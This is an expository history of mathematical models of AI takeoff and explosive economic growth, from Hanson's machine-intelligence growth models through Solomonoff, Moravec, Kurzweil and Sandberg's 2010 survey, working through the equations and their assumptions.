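# A history of quantitative models of AI takeoff, from Hanson's growth models to GATE

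## What a takeoff model is and the growth equation behind most of them

AI takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence goes from doing a modest share of human cognitive work to doing all of it and more. A takeoff model is a set of equations that estimates how fast this would happen, or how fast the economy would grow during that period. Economists, philosophers and forecasters have written such models since the late 1990s. The models use inputs such as the number of researchers, the computing power they have, and the share of income invested. From these they estimate quantities such as the annual growth rate of world output, the date by which machines could do all cognitive work, and the number of years between milestones.

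People use "takeoff speed" for at least three different quantities. One is the growth of gross world product (GWP), the value of everything the world economy produces in a year. Another is the growth of AI capability, for which modellers often use effective compute: physical computation multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that run on it. A third is the time between two levels of AI capability, which depends on the levels chosen. According to *Redefining Fast Takeoff*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom measures from human-level AI to superintelligent AI. The definition of takeoff above starts earlier, while people still do most of the work. *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* lists such definitions because people who argued for "slow" or "fast" takeoff often turned out to mean something unexpected when pressed to be precise.

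These quantities can rise at different times. One participant in the discussion of *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* tentatively doesn't expect the world economy to grow 25% in any year before AI is already very superhuman, at least if AI arrives soon, improves mainly through software and nobody deliberately slows down. Conversely, if AI stopped improving tomorrow, it could still raise output for years as firms adopted it.

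Most of these models build on an idea from the statistician I. J. Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good argued that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that far surpassed every human at intellectual activities could design better machines than humans can. Those machines could design better ones still, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind.

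Good's argument describes a feedback loop but doesn't establish how fast it runs. If each improvement is harder to find than the last, the loop can continue forever and still slow down. In the simplest models, the sign of one number determines whether it speeds up or slows down.

### The growth equation

Let y be whatever is growing: population, world output, the quality of AI software. The equation is

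dy/dt = s·y^(1+B)

Here dy/dt is the amount that y gains per year, s sets the initial pace, and B sets how the pace responds to size. Dividing both sides by y gives the growth rate, s·y^B. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, traces this form to a 1960 article on human population by the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues. They began by noting that exponential growth needs no interaction between the members of a population, since two groups that each grow at 3% a year also grow at 3% combined. B captures the net effect of the interactions in real populations, where people compete for land, which slows growth as numbers rise, and copy each other's inventions, which speeds it up.

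The table shows how y grows for three values of B when s = 3% a year and y starts at 1. Times are in years, and the last column gives the level of y after 67 years.

| B | First doubling | Second | Third | y after about 67 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 27.6 | 39.1 | 55.2 | 4 |
| 0 | 23.1 | 23.1 | 23.1 | 7.4 |
| 0.5 | 19.5 | 13.8 | 9.8 | infinite |

With B = 0 the growth rate never changes. This is exponential growth, and every doubling takes about 23 years.

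With B = −0.5, growth slows as y gets larger. The growth rate falls to 1.5% a year when y reaches 4 and to 0.3% when y reaches 100. The value of y still grows without limit, but each doubling takes 1.41 times as long as the one before.

With B = 0.5, growth is hyperbolic. The growth rate rises with size, so each doubling takes 71% as long as the one before. The doubling times of 19.5 years, 13.8 years, 9.8 years and so on sum to about 67 years, so infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time. The exact solution gives the same result. Starting from y = 1, it is y = (1 − sBt)^(−1/B), which goes to infinity as t approaches 1/(sB) = 1/0.015, or about 67 years.

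At any later moment, the time left before the infinity is 1 divided by B times the current growth rate. With B = 0.5, that is 67 years at 3% growth and less than seven years at 30%. Tom Davidson's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021) defines "explosive growth" as GWP growth above 30% a year, a threshold the example passes in year 60.

Small positive values of B are hard to detect in data. With B = 0.1, the first doubling takes 22.3 years, compared with 23.1 for exponential growth, and one recession could hide that difference. Yet the B = 0.1 curve also reaches infinity, after about 333 years. This is why Roodman, in a comment on *Does economic history point toward a singularity?*, objected to tests of whether B equals 1. He wrote that the important question is whether B is above zero. His own fit to world output since 10,000 BCE gave B = 0.55.

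### Where the exponent comes from

The growth equation only describes a curve. Modellers use growth economics to explain why B should take a particular value.

A production function is a formula that turns inputs into output. The most common one, named Cobb-Douglas, multiplies the inputs together after raising each to a power:

Y = A·K^α·L^(1−α)

Y is output, K is capital (machines and buildings), L is labour, A is the level of technology, and α is a number between zero and one that sets how much capital matters relative to labour. If K and L both double while A stays the same, output doubles. This property is called constant returns to scale. Intuitively, a second copy of the world's factories and workers would produce as much as the first.

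Technology behaves differently, because one person's use of an idea does not stop anyone else from using it. If A doubles along with K and L, output quadruples. *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman 2020) illustrates this with a toy economy that begins with one unit of every input and one unit of output a year. Over a generation, reinvestment adds one unit to each input, including technology, so every input is 2 and output is 4. In the next generation, reinvestment adds 4 units to each input, so every input is 6 and output is 36. Output grows by a factor of 4 and then by a factor of 9. If technology stays at 1, output instead goes 1, 2, 4, 8, which is ordinary exponential growth.

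So a lot depends on whether technology is part of the loop. Economists call a quantity exogenous if the modeller sets it from outside, and endogenous if the model determines it. Robert Solow's growth model of the 1950s made technology exogenous, improving at some constant rate, perhaps 1% a year, that the model did not explain. This produced the steady growth that industrial countries had seen, but it also implied that a society's wealth has no effect on how fast it invents things. Later economists, including Paul Romer, made technology endogenous by letting people invest in it. Roodman finds that if every input is endogenous, constant positive growth is generally impossible and the system tends either to explode or to decay, so models of this family produce steady growth when the modeller builds it in.

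Making technology endogenous requires an equation for where ideas come from. This is the idea production function:

dA/dt = δ·L^λ·A^φ

The left side is the amount of new technology per year. L is now research effort, for instance the number of researchers. The constant δ converts effort into ideas and mostly sets the units. The exponent λ measures how much adding researchers increases output. At λ = 1, twice as many researchers produce twice as many ideas, and below 1 they partly duplicate each other's work. The exponent φ measures how existing knowledge affects further research. If φ is positive, old ideas help people find new ones. If it is negative, each discovery makes the next one harder because the easy ones are found first.

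Dividing by A again gives the growth rate of technology, δ·L^λ·A^(φ−1). If φ is below 1, a fixed number of researchers produces slower and slower growth, and keeping growth steady requires more and more researchers. Economists call this semi-endogenous growth. Roodman cites an estimate by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, based on American data from 1930 to 2015, that corresponds to φ = −2.1. With λ = 1, research effort would then have to grow by 3.1% a year for technology to improve by 1% a year.

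If machines do the research, as Good imagined, and effective research effort rises in proportion to A, then L can be replaced with a multiple of A. The idea production function becomes dA/dt = (constant)·A^(λ+φ), which is the growth equation with B = λ + φ − 1. Growth accelerates if λ + φ is greater than 1 and slows if it is less. In later models of AI research, the same threshold is written as r = 1. Bloom's estimate would put B far below zero.

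That estimate does not settle the matter, because it describes a whole national economy, and AI software may be easier or harder to improve than the average technology. There can also be more than one feedback loop. *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* argues that, with diminishing returns to research, steady growth needs an exponentially growing population, but growth can still accelerate if more output also leads to more people. The number of researchers may then rise fast enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

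One more piece decides how much any of this matters outside the laboratory. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input, or one task, can stand in for another. Suppose output depends equally on machines K and people L through

Y = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

where the elasticity is 1/(1 − ρ). Start with one unit of each and multiply the machines by 100 while the number of people stays the same. With an elasticity of 2, output rises about thirtyfold. With an elasticity of 1, which is the Cobb-Douglas case, it rises tenfold. With an elasticity of 0.5 it does not quite double, and no quantity of machines will ever get it past 2. Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, call the case below 1 a "weak link" production function, because the scarcest input holds back the total.

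The same logic applies to research. If some research tasks still need people and nothing can easily replace those tasks, then research effort does not rise in proportion to A, and the step that produced B = λ + φ − 1 fails. Two modellers who agree on λ and φ can still predict very different takeoffs if only one of them thinks the remaining human tasks are a bottleneck.

### How to read a finite-time infinity

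Von Foerster and his colleagues fitted the hyperbolic case to two thousand years of population estimates and calculated that population would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. They evidently meant the exact day as a joke. World population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and has since fallen by half.

No population or economy can be infinite, so the equation must stop holding before the date it gives for infinity. In the example with B = 0.5, y reaches a million times its starting level about 24 days before that date, and is then doubling in about a week. The equation assumes that each increase in y immediately becomes new research, factories or people, which immediately increase y again. That approximation is tolerable at 3% growth a year, but absurd when everything must double within a week.

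Roodman names several things the equation leaves out that would matter by then. Innovations take time to spread, and a simulation that moves in fixed time steps produces very large numbers but never reaches infinity. The model also fixes how much people save and what they invest in, though people change both when circumstances change radically. Production also uses up energy and natural resources. When he added a resource stock that economic activity depletes, the simulated economy took off as before and then collapsed.

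Some growth theorists have gone further and rejected hyperbolic equations outright. Solow objected that these equations imply a quantity will exceed "any stated bound before Christmas," which is a much stronger claim than that it will do so eventually. Sandberg, in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, describes a stricter form of this position, which requires that knowledge neither becomes infinite at a finite date nor starts from zero at one. The first condition rules out positive B and the second rules out negative B, leaving only exponential growth. The B = −0.5 curve, for example, fails the second condition because, run backwards, it reaches zero about 67 years before the start.

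Sandberg replies that a simplified model of a complicated process doesn't need to hold for all time, since it can describe the present and near future well and still break down later. This seems right, but it is also a problem for enthusiasts, because the equation doesn't show where it stops applying. If some neglected limit takes hold at y = 4, the B = 0.5 economy has only gone from 3% growth to 6% over 33 years. If the limit takes hold at y = 100, growth has reached 30% a year. The date of the infinity is the same in both cases, so it can't be used to predict which we would get.

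The economist Robin Hanson applied growth models to machine intelligence between 1998 and 2001. Sandberg surveyed mathematical models of a "technological singularity" in 2010, and Eliezer Yudkowsky set out a research agenda in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* in 2013. Work on automation, bottlenecks and the definition of takeoff followed between 2014 and 2018. David Roodman, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, published his stochastic model of world output in 2020. His colleague Tom Davidson published a report on explosive growth in 2021 and a compute-centric model of takeoff in 2023. In 2025 the research organisation Epoch AI released GATE, which models AI development and the wider economy together. Several models of AI research that accelerates itself also appeared between 2024 and 2026.

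## Hanson's growth models of machine intelligence, 1998–2001

Robin Hanson trained as a physicist and worked in the aerospace industry before earning a doctorate in social science in 1997. In September 1998 he announced *Economic Growth Assuming Machine Intelligence* on a futurist mailing list, and he later revised it as *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* (2001). Economists since David Ricardo in 1821 had recognised that machines could replace workers, yet machines had mostly made workers more valuable. Hanson's model allowed for both effects by letting the price of computers fall.

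By machine intelligence he meant either AI or "uploads", which are computer simulations of particular human brains. The equations are the same for both.

### When a machine worker pays for itself

Hanson starts from a Cobb-Douglas production function with one extra input:

Y = A·L^α·K^β·M^γ

M is ordinary computers, and K is all other capital, including education. Labour L is the sum of human workers H and machine workers U, so one machine worker adds exactly as much labour as one human and can substitute for them. Ordinary computers complement labour by making each worker more productive. Both kinds of machine have the same price P per unit.

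An investor who buys a computer has to earn interest on the purchase and make up for the value the computer loses as newer ones get cheaper. If the interest rate is I and computer prices fall at rate d, a machine bought at price P must earn (I + d)·P a year. When prices halve every two years, d is about 35%, so with interest at 5%, a $100,000 machine would have to earn about $40,000 a year.

While human wages are below (I + d)·P, nobody buys machine workers and U stays at zero. Once P has fallen far enough, investors buy them until the extra labour has pushed the wage down to that amount. The change happens when computers that could already do the work in principle become cheap enough to employ, so it doesn't require a breakthrough on any particular date.

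### From 4.3% growth to 45%

Let a be the growth rate of technology and n the growth rate of the human population. Before the switch, output grows at the steady rate

(a + αn + γd) / (1 − β − γ)

The numerator adds up the outside sources of growth: better technology, more people and cheaper computers. The denominator is below one because people use part of any extra output to buy more capital and computers, which raise output again.

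After the switch, investors can buy labour too. The human population drops out of the formula, and labour's exponent joins that of computers:

(a + (α + γ)d) / (1 − β − α − γ)

Hanson sets α = 0.25, β = 0.5 and γ = 0.02, with technology growing at 1% a year, population at 1.5%, and computer prices halving every two years. Before the switch the formula gives 0.0207/0.48, or 4.3% a year, and output doubles every 16 years. After it, the formula gives 0.1036/0.23, or 45%, and output doubles every 18 months. (The 45% is an instantaneous rate, which compounds to about 57% over a full year.)

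The numerator rises fivefold because the supply of workers now depends on computer prices, which fall by 35% a year, instead of on population, which grows by 1.5%. The denominator roughly halves because output can now be used to buy workers too.

That denominator makes the 45% figure unreliable. Hanson's exponents add up to 0.77, so doubling every input raises output by only about 71%. He assumed these diminishing returns to rule out growth that accelerates forever, but noted that growth theorists often prefer constant or increasing returns. If the exponents added up to 1, the denominator after the switch would be zero and there would be no steady growth rate. Even raising each exponent by a fifth, while lowering technology growth to keep the starting rate the same, cuts the new doubling time from 18 months to less than six. The model gives a good reason to expect much faster growth once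 machines can replace workers, but not a precise estimate of how much faster.

### Wages, and jobs that only people can do

Before the switch, wages rise in line with output per person, at about 2.8% a year in Hanson's example. Afterwards they fall with the price of computers, halving every two years even though output doubles every 18 months. Wages fall because the number of workers, almost all of them machines, doubles about every ten months. They could drop below what a human needs to live on. Hanson compares this to Thomas Malthus's account of population, in which population grows faster than production and income per head falls.

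People could still become very rich as owners. If they kept a constant fraction of all capital, including machine workers or the debts those workers owe, their income would grow with output.

Wages could also keep rising if customers insisted on having humans do some jobs, for instance because being served by a person carries status. Hanson models this by letting the human share of output fall to 0.05 rather than zero. Growth then slows modestly, with output doubling every 27 months instead of every 18, but human wages rise with output again.

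### Automating one job at a time

In the simple model, machines go from doing no human jobs to competing for all of them at once. Hanson therefore built a second version with a continuous range of jobs, ordered by the size of humans' advantage over computers. Computers do every job below some border, and people do the rest. As computers get cheaper, the border moves up, and labour's exponent shifts gradually from people to machines.

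How quickly computers take over jobs depends on how much the human advantage varies between jobs. Suppose that advantage is three times as large at the 75th percentile job as at the 25th. For computers to go from doing 25% of jobs to 75%, output per person has to rise ninefold relative to the cost of a computer. It has to triple because the job at the border between human and computer work is now three times as hard for computers, and triple again because people are left with a third as many jobs. Hanson calculates that this could take four years, with computer prices falling by a factor of four and output per person growing 22% a year. That growth rate already assumes a boom. At the earlier rate of 2.8%, the change would still take only about six years.

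Hanson later described this process in *Economics Of The Singularity* (IEEE Spectrum, 2008) as an ocean of machine tasks rising over a landscape of human ones. If the landscape has a wide plateau, where people have about the same advantage in many jobs, a small rise in the ocean floods all of it. He expected such a plateau if the cheapest smart machines were brain emulations, since these would be about as good as people at most tasks.

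Wages eventually fall in this version too, unless the human advantage grows without limit towards the top of the range. A third version, which separates hardware, software and education, gives much the same results.

Hanson makes the same optimistic assumption about bottlenecks in all three versions. He writes that jobs "strongly" complement each other, but his formula multiplies their contributions together, which gives an elasticity of substitution of exactly one. The jobs that people still do can therefore slow growth but never cap it. Later task-based models allow elasticities below one.

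### Letting technology respond to growth

In the main model, technology and computer prices improve at fixed rates however fast the economy grows. Hanson tried one endogenous variant, based on learning by doing. Technology rises with total past output raised to the power φ, and computer prices fall as the total number of computers ever made rises, with exponent ψ. The growth rate becomes

αn / (1 − β − φ − γ/(1 − ψ))

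Hanson chose φ = 0.23 and ψ = 0.89 so that output would again double every 16 years at the start. The last term multiplies the computer share by about nine. The denominator starts at 0.087, and moving one percentage point of output from human labour to machines subtracts 0.09, which makes it negative.

Lowering the human share from 0.25 to 0.241 therefore cuts the doubling time from 16 years to 13 months. In the exogenous model, the same change only cuts it to 14 years. At a share of 0.24, the denominator is negative, no steady growth rate exists, and growth keeps accelerating. The 13-month figure depends on unrounded exponents, and using φ and ψ as printed gives a doubling time of about 15 months.

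Taken literally, this variant implies that growth explodes after machines take over 4% of human labour's share. It seems more likely that Hanson's exponents, which he chose to match a single growth rate, put the economy far too close to the threshold for explosive growth. He didn't rely on the variant. In a mailing-list reply, *Re: Economic Growth Assuming Machine Intelligence* (1998), he explained that endogenous models make large changes in growth easier to produce and that economists agree less about how to build them. He used exogenous technology "to avoid the accusation that I cooked my big growth speedup implications."

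### The investment essay and the year 2150

A few months earlier, Hanson had been much more sceptical that one technology could speed up the economy. *Is a singularity just around the corner?* (1998) treats growth as depending on how much people invest and what return they get.

The essay's main argument is that investors compete away the extra profit from promising projects. Anyone can start such a project, so investors race to start each one as soon as it offers the market rate of return, even though it would earn more if they all waited. A technology that makes good projects better may therefore leave growth unchanged. To raise growth a lot, it has to raise the return on the worst project that anyone still funds, which means improving almost every kind of capital. Free electricity generation, for instance, wouldn't be enough, because most of what consumers pay for electricity is the cost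 of transporting it.

Hanson thought that many technologies together might eventually be enough. He assumed that investors require a return of 3% a year plus the growth rate of consumption per person. He divided total economic growth by that return to get what he called the savings fraction, which is savings divided by the share of an investment's benefits that the investor keeps. His figures are 13% for 1750, 34% for 1825, 50% for 1905 and 68% for 1995 (3.4% growth divided by a 5% return). Continuing the trend gives nearly 100% around 2150.

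Writing σ for the savings fraction and keeping population growth at its 1995 rate of 1.4%, his equations give

total growth = 1.6% × σ/(1 − σ)

Growth is 3.4% when σ is 68%, 14% when it is 90%, and 30% when it is 95%. As σ approaches 100%, growth increases without limit. But Hanson calculated σ from growth rates rather than measuring it, so extending it in a straight line to 100% amounts to assuming that growth is roughly hyperbolic as 2150 approaches.

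In a commentary published with the essay, Nick Bostrom pointed out that the trend rested on only three data points without the 1750 figure, which Hanson had called very crude. Bostrom also suggested that people might have saved more because saving had become safer. Hanson accepted that the extrapolation was "especially problematic" and said he had offered it mainly to show where the economy had been within the model. He was already working on a different description of history.

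### History as a sequence of growth modes

*Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), which Hanson revised in 2000, uses 54 estimates of world output spanning the period from two million years ago to the present. Most come from the economic historian Brad De Long, who derived his early figures from population estimates. Roodman credits Hanson with being the first to analyse output instead of population over so long a period.

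Hanson thought history might consist of a few long eras of steady exponential growth, each much faster than the last. He first added several exponential curves together. A sum of four fit the data with an average error of 1.8%, compared with 10% for the best hyperbolic curve, which reached infinity in 2004. One of the four, with a doubling time of 58 years, seemed only to smooth the industrial revolution. He then combined the curves with a formula that lets each transition be sudden or gradual, and three curves were enough to fit the data.

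| Mode | Doubling time | Becomes the largest part of output |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | about 2,000,000 BCE |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BCE |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 CE |

The world economy was doubling about every 15 years when Hanson wrote, not every 6.3 years as in his model. He attributed the gap to the industrial transition still being under way. The 6.3-year figure is therefore partly a prediction, and the projection of the next growth mode depends on it.

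Hanson made that projection by assuming that the next speed-up would be as large as an earlier one. The farming economy doubled about 240 times as fast as the hunting economy, and the industrial economy about 145 times as fast as the farming economy. He also compared hunting with the growth of animal brains, which had doubled in size every 34 million years. Dividing the industrial economy's doubling time of 6.3 years by these ratios gives a new doubling time of 1.3 to 2.3 weeks.

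The date of the next growth mode was much less certain. If industry lasted for as many doublings of output as hunting or farming had, the next mode should have arrived in 1976 or 1996. The comparison with brain growth gave 2072, and another way of counting gave dates from 2067 to 2120. When Hanson refitted the model using only data up to 1900, the industrial doubling time was almost the same, at 6.4 years, but the start of industrial dominance moved from 2020 to about 2060. He concluded that the model was worse at predicting timing than growth rates.

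The changes between Hanson's drafts are also a reason to doubt his growth rates. In June 1998, in *Long-Run Growth Trends*, he expected a new doubling time of between one month and four years. *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* cites a median projection of one to two years, with the transition around 2025, but it did not happen by then. By May 2000, his estimate of the doubling time had fallen to weeks. Over those two years, he had changed his data and the way he joined the curves.

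It is also hard to say what the modes are. Roodman points out that adding exponentials together implies that every later revolution was already growing among our ape-like ancestors, too small to notice. This is impossible to take literally, because a farming economy that doubled every 909 years and caught up with hunting in 4856 BCE would have been less than 10⁻⁶⁰⁰ times the size of the hunting economy two million years ago. Hanson more plausibly suggests that a new mode may be impossible until the economy reaches some minimum size, density or level of technology, but that gives no particular reason for the next jump to resemble earlier ones. Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* makes a similar point, while still calling the extrapolation a reasonable best guess.

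Hanson used the growth modes to defend his machine intelligence model. The model's growth rate of 45% a year would be a smaller proportional jump than the one from hunting to farming, though it looks absurd next to twentieth-century growth. This is a fair reply to anyone who would immediately reject the result, but it doesn't show that machines will cause the next jump.

### What the machine worker leaves out

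With Hanson's model, economists could study how cheap substitutes for workers would affect growth and wages without first predicting how AI would develop. In his 2008 article, he stressed that the forecast doesn't depend on how quickly machines become more intelligent, because it is enough that they can do most important mental tasks as well as people.

Hanson's model cannot represent machines that are smarter than people. Each machine worker counts as one unit of labour and can improve only by becoming cheaper. In the main model, machine workers also don't speed up research. Technology keeps improving at 1% a year while the number of workers doubles every ten months, so Good's loop, in which machines design better machines, never starts.

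In his reply to Bostrom, Hanson wrote that he was "more skeptical" about how fast early breakthroughs in superintelligence would lead to more advanced ones, and he expected many competing agents to remain. Eliezer Yudkowsky disagreed with Hanson from the start. In a reply the day after the paper's announcement, Yudkowsky (1998) called its subject a "Weak Singularity" and said he didn't think one was probable.

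## Mathematical models of the singularity as surveyed in 2010

Yudkowsky's "Weak Singularity" was one of many uses of the word "singularity". Stanislaw Ulam recalled in 1958 that he and John von Neumann had discussed technology approaching "some essential singularity" in human history, and the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge brought the term into wider use from 1983. Sandberg, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, found nine meanings of the term when he surveyed the literature in 2010.

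| Meaning | What happens | In Sandberg's growth group |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technology grows exponentially or faster | Yes |
| Self-improving technology | Better technology speeds up the development of technology | Yes |
| Intelligence explosion | Smarter systems make themselves smarter still | Yes |
| Emergence of superintelligence | Someone creates a smarter-than-human mind | No |
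| Prediction horizon | People can no longer predict what comes next | No |
| Phase transition | Society or life shifts to a new form of organisation | No |
| Complexity disaster | Growing interconnection raises both payoffs and instability until there is a crisis | Yes |
| Inflexion point | Growth follows an S-curve and begins to slow | Partly |
| Infinite progress | Progress becomes infinitely fast at a finite date | No |

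Infinite progress is also about growth, but Sandberg thought that few people, if any, found it plausible. Many of the equations in his survey produce it anyway. The survey includes Hanson's models, the population models of von Foerster and the economist Michael Kremer, and several attempts to model what happens when computers help to improve computers.

### Solomonoff's research community

In *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985), the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff supposed that machines could already do computer science about as well as people, and asked what would happen if someone kept buying more of them.

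Let C be the size of the computer science community, including machines, with C = 1 at the start. R is the amount spent on machines each year, and x is the computing power that one dollar buys, which also starts at 1. The number of human researchers stays constant, so the community grows only through purchases:

C' = R·x

The mark on C' means its rate of change per year. Since the community works on better computers, x grows at a rate proportional to the community's size:

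x'/x = A·C

Solomonoff chose A so that the original community would double x every four years, which gives A = ln(2)/4, or 0.1733. Dividing the first equation by the second gives dC/dx = R/(A·C), or A·C·dC = R·dx. Adding up both sides from the starting point gives A(C² − 1)/2 = R(x − 1). Since C' equals R·x, the result is

C' = A(C² − 1)/2 + R

Once C is large, the C² term dominates and the model reduces to the growth equation with B = 1. The community reaches infinite size at a finite date for any positive R. Solomonoff calculated how long this takes, and Sandberg repeated his figures. Integrating the equation directly gives slightly shorter times, perhaps because Solomonoff solved it in small numerical steps.

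| R | Years to infinity, as published | Years to infinity, integrated directly |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.62 | 4.52 |
| 0.1 | 11.11 | 11.00 |
| 0.01 | 21.51 | 21.38 |

With R = 1, one year's spending at the starting price would buy machines equal to the whole human community. Cutting the budget by a factor of 100 makes the process take less than five times as long, because its length depends mostly on how fast prices fall.

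For a realistic case, Solomonoff guessed that hardware equivalent to one human brain cost $10 million in 1985. Ten thousand such machines, enough to match the world's computer scientists, would have cost $100 billion. If prices halved every four years, they would cost about $100 million in 2025. Spending $10 million a year from then on corresponds to R = 0.1, so the infinity would arrive around 2036. He wrote that "infinity is a bit high" but thought a hundredfold growth of the community in those 11 years was very likely.

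Even the hundredfold growth requires hardware to improve much faster than before. In the model, C reaches 10 after 9.8 years and 100 after 10.9, and between those dates computing becomes 100 times cheaper, which would take 27 years at the original pace. Machines might design new chips that quickly, but in the model factories also build and deliver them without delay. Solomonoff recognised that the continued fall in prices was the critical assumption. He pointed out that past falls had depended on radically new technologies, such as transistors and integrated circuits, and that expecting more of them was partly a matter of faith.

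His second equation is also an optimistic version of the idea production function, with λ = 1 and φ = 1. It implies that a community of fixed size could halve the price of computing every four years forever. If the community was growing while prices fell at that rate, then φ was below 1. Repeating the derivation with other values of φ shows that growth still accelerates if φ is above zero but slows if it is below zero. The model therefore still reaches infinity if research gets somewhat harder, but not if it gets harder as steeply as Bloom's estimate implies.

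In an afterthought, Solomonoff suggested an error in the other direction. Human scientists share ideas through speech and writing, which carry very little information, while the parts of one large machine could share everything. He therefore expected a machine n times as large to be much more than n times as productive.

His model starts only once somebody has written the software. In *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, Shulman and Sandberg (2010) found that Solomonoff, Moravec and Vinge all assumed that software of roughly human ability would probably follow within two decades once cheap hardware matched the brain. None of the equations supports that assumption.

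### Which feedback loops reach infinity

Vinge's essay *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) argues that minds smarter than ours would speed up progress, including progress in creating still smarter minds. The roboticist Hans Moravec tried to express this argument mathematically in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (1999).

Let W be the world's knowledge and V the speed of its computers. Moravec initially assumed that each addition to knowledge multiplies speed, so V = e^W, and chose units that made all the constants equal to one. If people alone do the research, knowledge grows steadily (W' = 1) and computer speed grows exponentially. If computers do all of it, W' = V, which gives V = −1/t, where time t starts negative and V becomes infinite as t reaches zero.

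In the version he considered most realistic, people keep working while computers gradually overtake them:

W' = 1 + V, which gives V = 1/(e^(−t) − 1)

For a long time, this looks like ordinary exponential growth. Computers contribute as much as people when V = 1, at t = −0.69. When people work alone, speed doubles every 0.69 time units, so speed becomes infinite exactly one normal doubling time after computers match people's contribution. If that doubling time is two years, speed becomes infinite two years after that point. Even four years before speed becomes infinite, computers are only a third faster than the old trend predicts.

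Moravec admitted that V = e^W was "surely too optimistic". Some innovations multiply each other's effects, as when a better algorithm runs on a better chip. But new knowledge also makes older knowledge obsolete, and searching through more of it takes more computation. He tried weaker relationships and was surprised that some still produced an infinity. This happens if V grows as W², for instance because computers become both faster and more numerous as knowledge grows, but if V is only proportional to W, growth is exponential.

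Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, looked for the boundary using a single quantity x that starts at 1.

| x' | Solution | Reaches infinity |
|---|---|---|
| x | e^t | Never |
| x^(1 + 1/n) | (n/(n − t))^n | At t = n |
| x(1 + ln x) | exp(e^t − 1) | Never |
| x(1 + ln x)² | exp(t/(1 − t)) | At t = 1 |

The doubling times explain the pattern. With any power of x above 1, they have a finite sum, as in the earlier example with B = 0.5. With x(1 + ln x), they shrink roughly like 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, a series whose sum grows without limit. Squaring the logarithmic factor makes them shrink roughly like 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, a series with a finite sum.

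Sandberg mistakenly describes Moravec's weaker relationships between V and W as "concave", meaning that each addition to knowledge increases speed by less than the last. But with V = W², each addition increases speed by more. If V were a concave function of W and computers did all the research, growth could be at most exponential. Moravec's results therefore don't show that the infinity still occurs with diminishing returns to knowledge.

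### Why Kurzweil's singularity is finite

The inventor Ray Kurzweil did more than anyone to popularise the singularity, but his model never reaches infinity. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) reported that the computing speed a dollar could buy doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years until 1966, and every year by the time he wrote. He wanted an equation in which the exponential growth rate grows.

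He gave one in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), an appendix to his book *The Singularity Is Near*. Computer power V is proportional to knowledge W, and knowledge grows in proportion to computer power:

V = c₁W and W' = c₂V

Together these give W' = c₁c₂W, which is ordinary exponential growth. Kurzweil then added the resources that society devotes to computation, N, and assumed that they grow exponentially, N = c₃e^(c₄t). If the growth of knowledge depends on N multiplied by V, then

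W' = c₁c₂c₃e^(c₄t)·W

The growth rate of W is everything in front of W on the right-hand side. It rises exponentially, so W grows double-exponentially:

W = W₀·exp((c₁c₂c₃/c₄)·e^(c₄t))

To see how this differs from hyperbolic growth, suppose the growth rate starts at 3% a year and doubles every decade. It reaches 6% after ten years, 12% after twenty and 96% after fifty. The growth rate soon becomes enormous, but it is finite at every date because it depends on time rather than on W.

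Sandberg objected that the model doesn't explain why N should depend only on time. More knowledge would presumably make the economy richer and let it spend more on computers. He argued that any such feedback would produce an infinity in finite time. That is slightly too strong, since Moravec's table shows that logarithmic feedback wouldn't be enough. But if N rose with even a small power of W, such as W^0.1, the model would reach infinity in finite time. Kurzweil's finite result depends on treating resources as exogenous.

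Kurzweil considered W' = W^a with a above 1, knowing that it reaches infinity in a finite time. He rejected it because he found infinite knowledge hard to imagine in a world with finite matter and energy. However, finite resources would eventually stop double-exponential growth too. His better argument was that the historical data matched a double exponential. He also derived one from the value of networks, which he took to be proportional to n·log(n) for n users. This gives the x(1 + ln x) entry in Moravec's table, and a slightly stronger network effect would have produced the infinity he wanted to avoid.

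### Increasing returns and hand-picked data

Sandberg's "most solid finding" was that even small increasing returns in a growth model can produce radical growth. Feedback loops too weak to do this separately can also do it together. In one model he describes, new technology depends on existing technology with exponent θ and on the capital used in research with exponent β. The model can reach infinity with a fixed population if θ + β is above 1, so θ = 0.7 and β = 0.4 are enough.

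One contributor to Hanson's collection of *comments on Vinge's Singularity* objected that "a simple resistive term" can remove any singularity, but whether it does depends on how the resistance grows. Sandberg's survey includes a model of cities by Luís Bettencourt and colleagues, in which larger cities produce more per person but each unit of infrastructure needs a fixed amount of upkeep. A small enough city shrinks under this upkeep, while a city above a certain size produces more than its upkeep requires and still grows toward infinity. Bettencourt and colleagues expected resources to run short first, after which the city would collapse unless innovations arrived at ever shorter intervals.

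The finding doesn't establish when radical growth would begin. Moravec's equation reaches infinity at t = 1 with an exponent of 2, but not until t = 100 with an exponent of 1.01. The finding also doesn't show that real economies have increasing returns overall. Sandberg wrote that the real issue was whether models with "a strong mapping to reality" behave this way.

He was sceptical of one popular way of answering that question with data. Several authors listed major turning points in evolution and history, often called paradigm shifts, and looked for a trend in the gaps between them. Theodore Modis fitted an S-curve to such a list and placed the present near the curve's midpoint, where growth starts to slow. Kurzweil plotted the same data and concluded that the rate of paradigm shifts was doubling every decade. Gerald Hawkins used only five data points to derive a series of "mindsteps" that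 converges on 2053.

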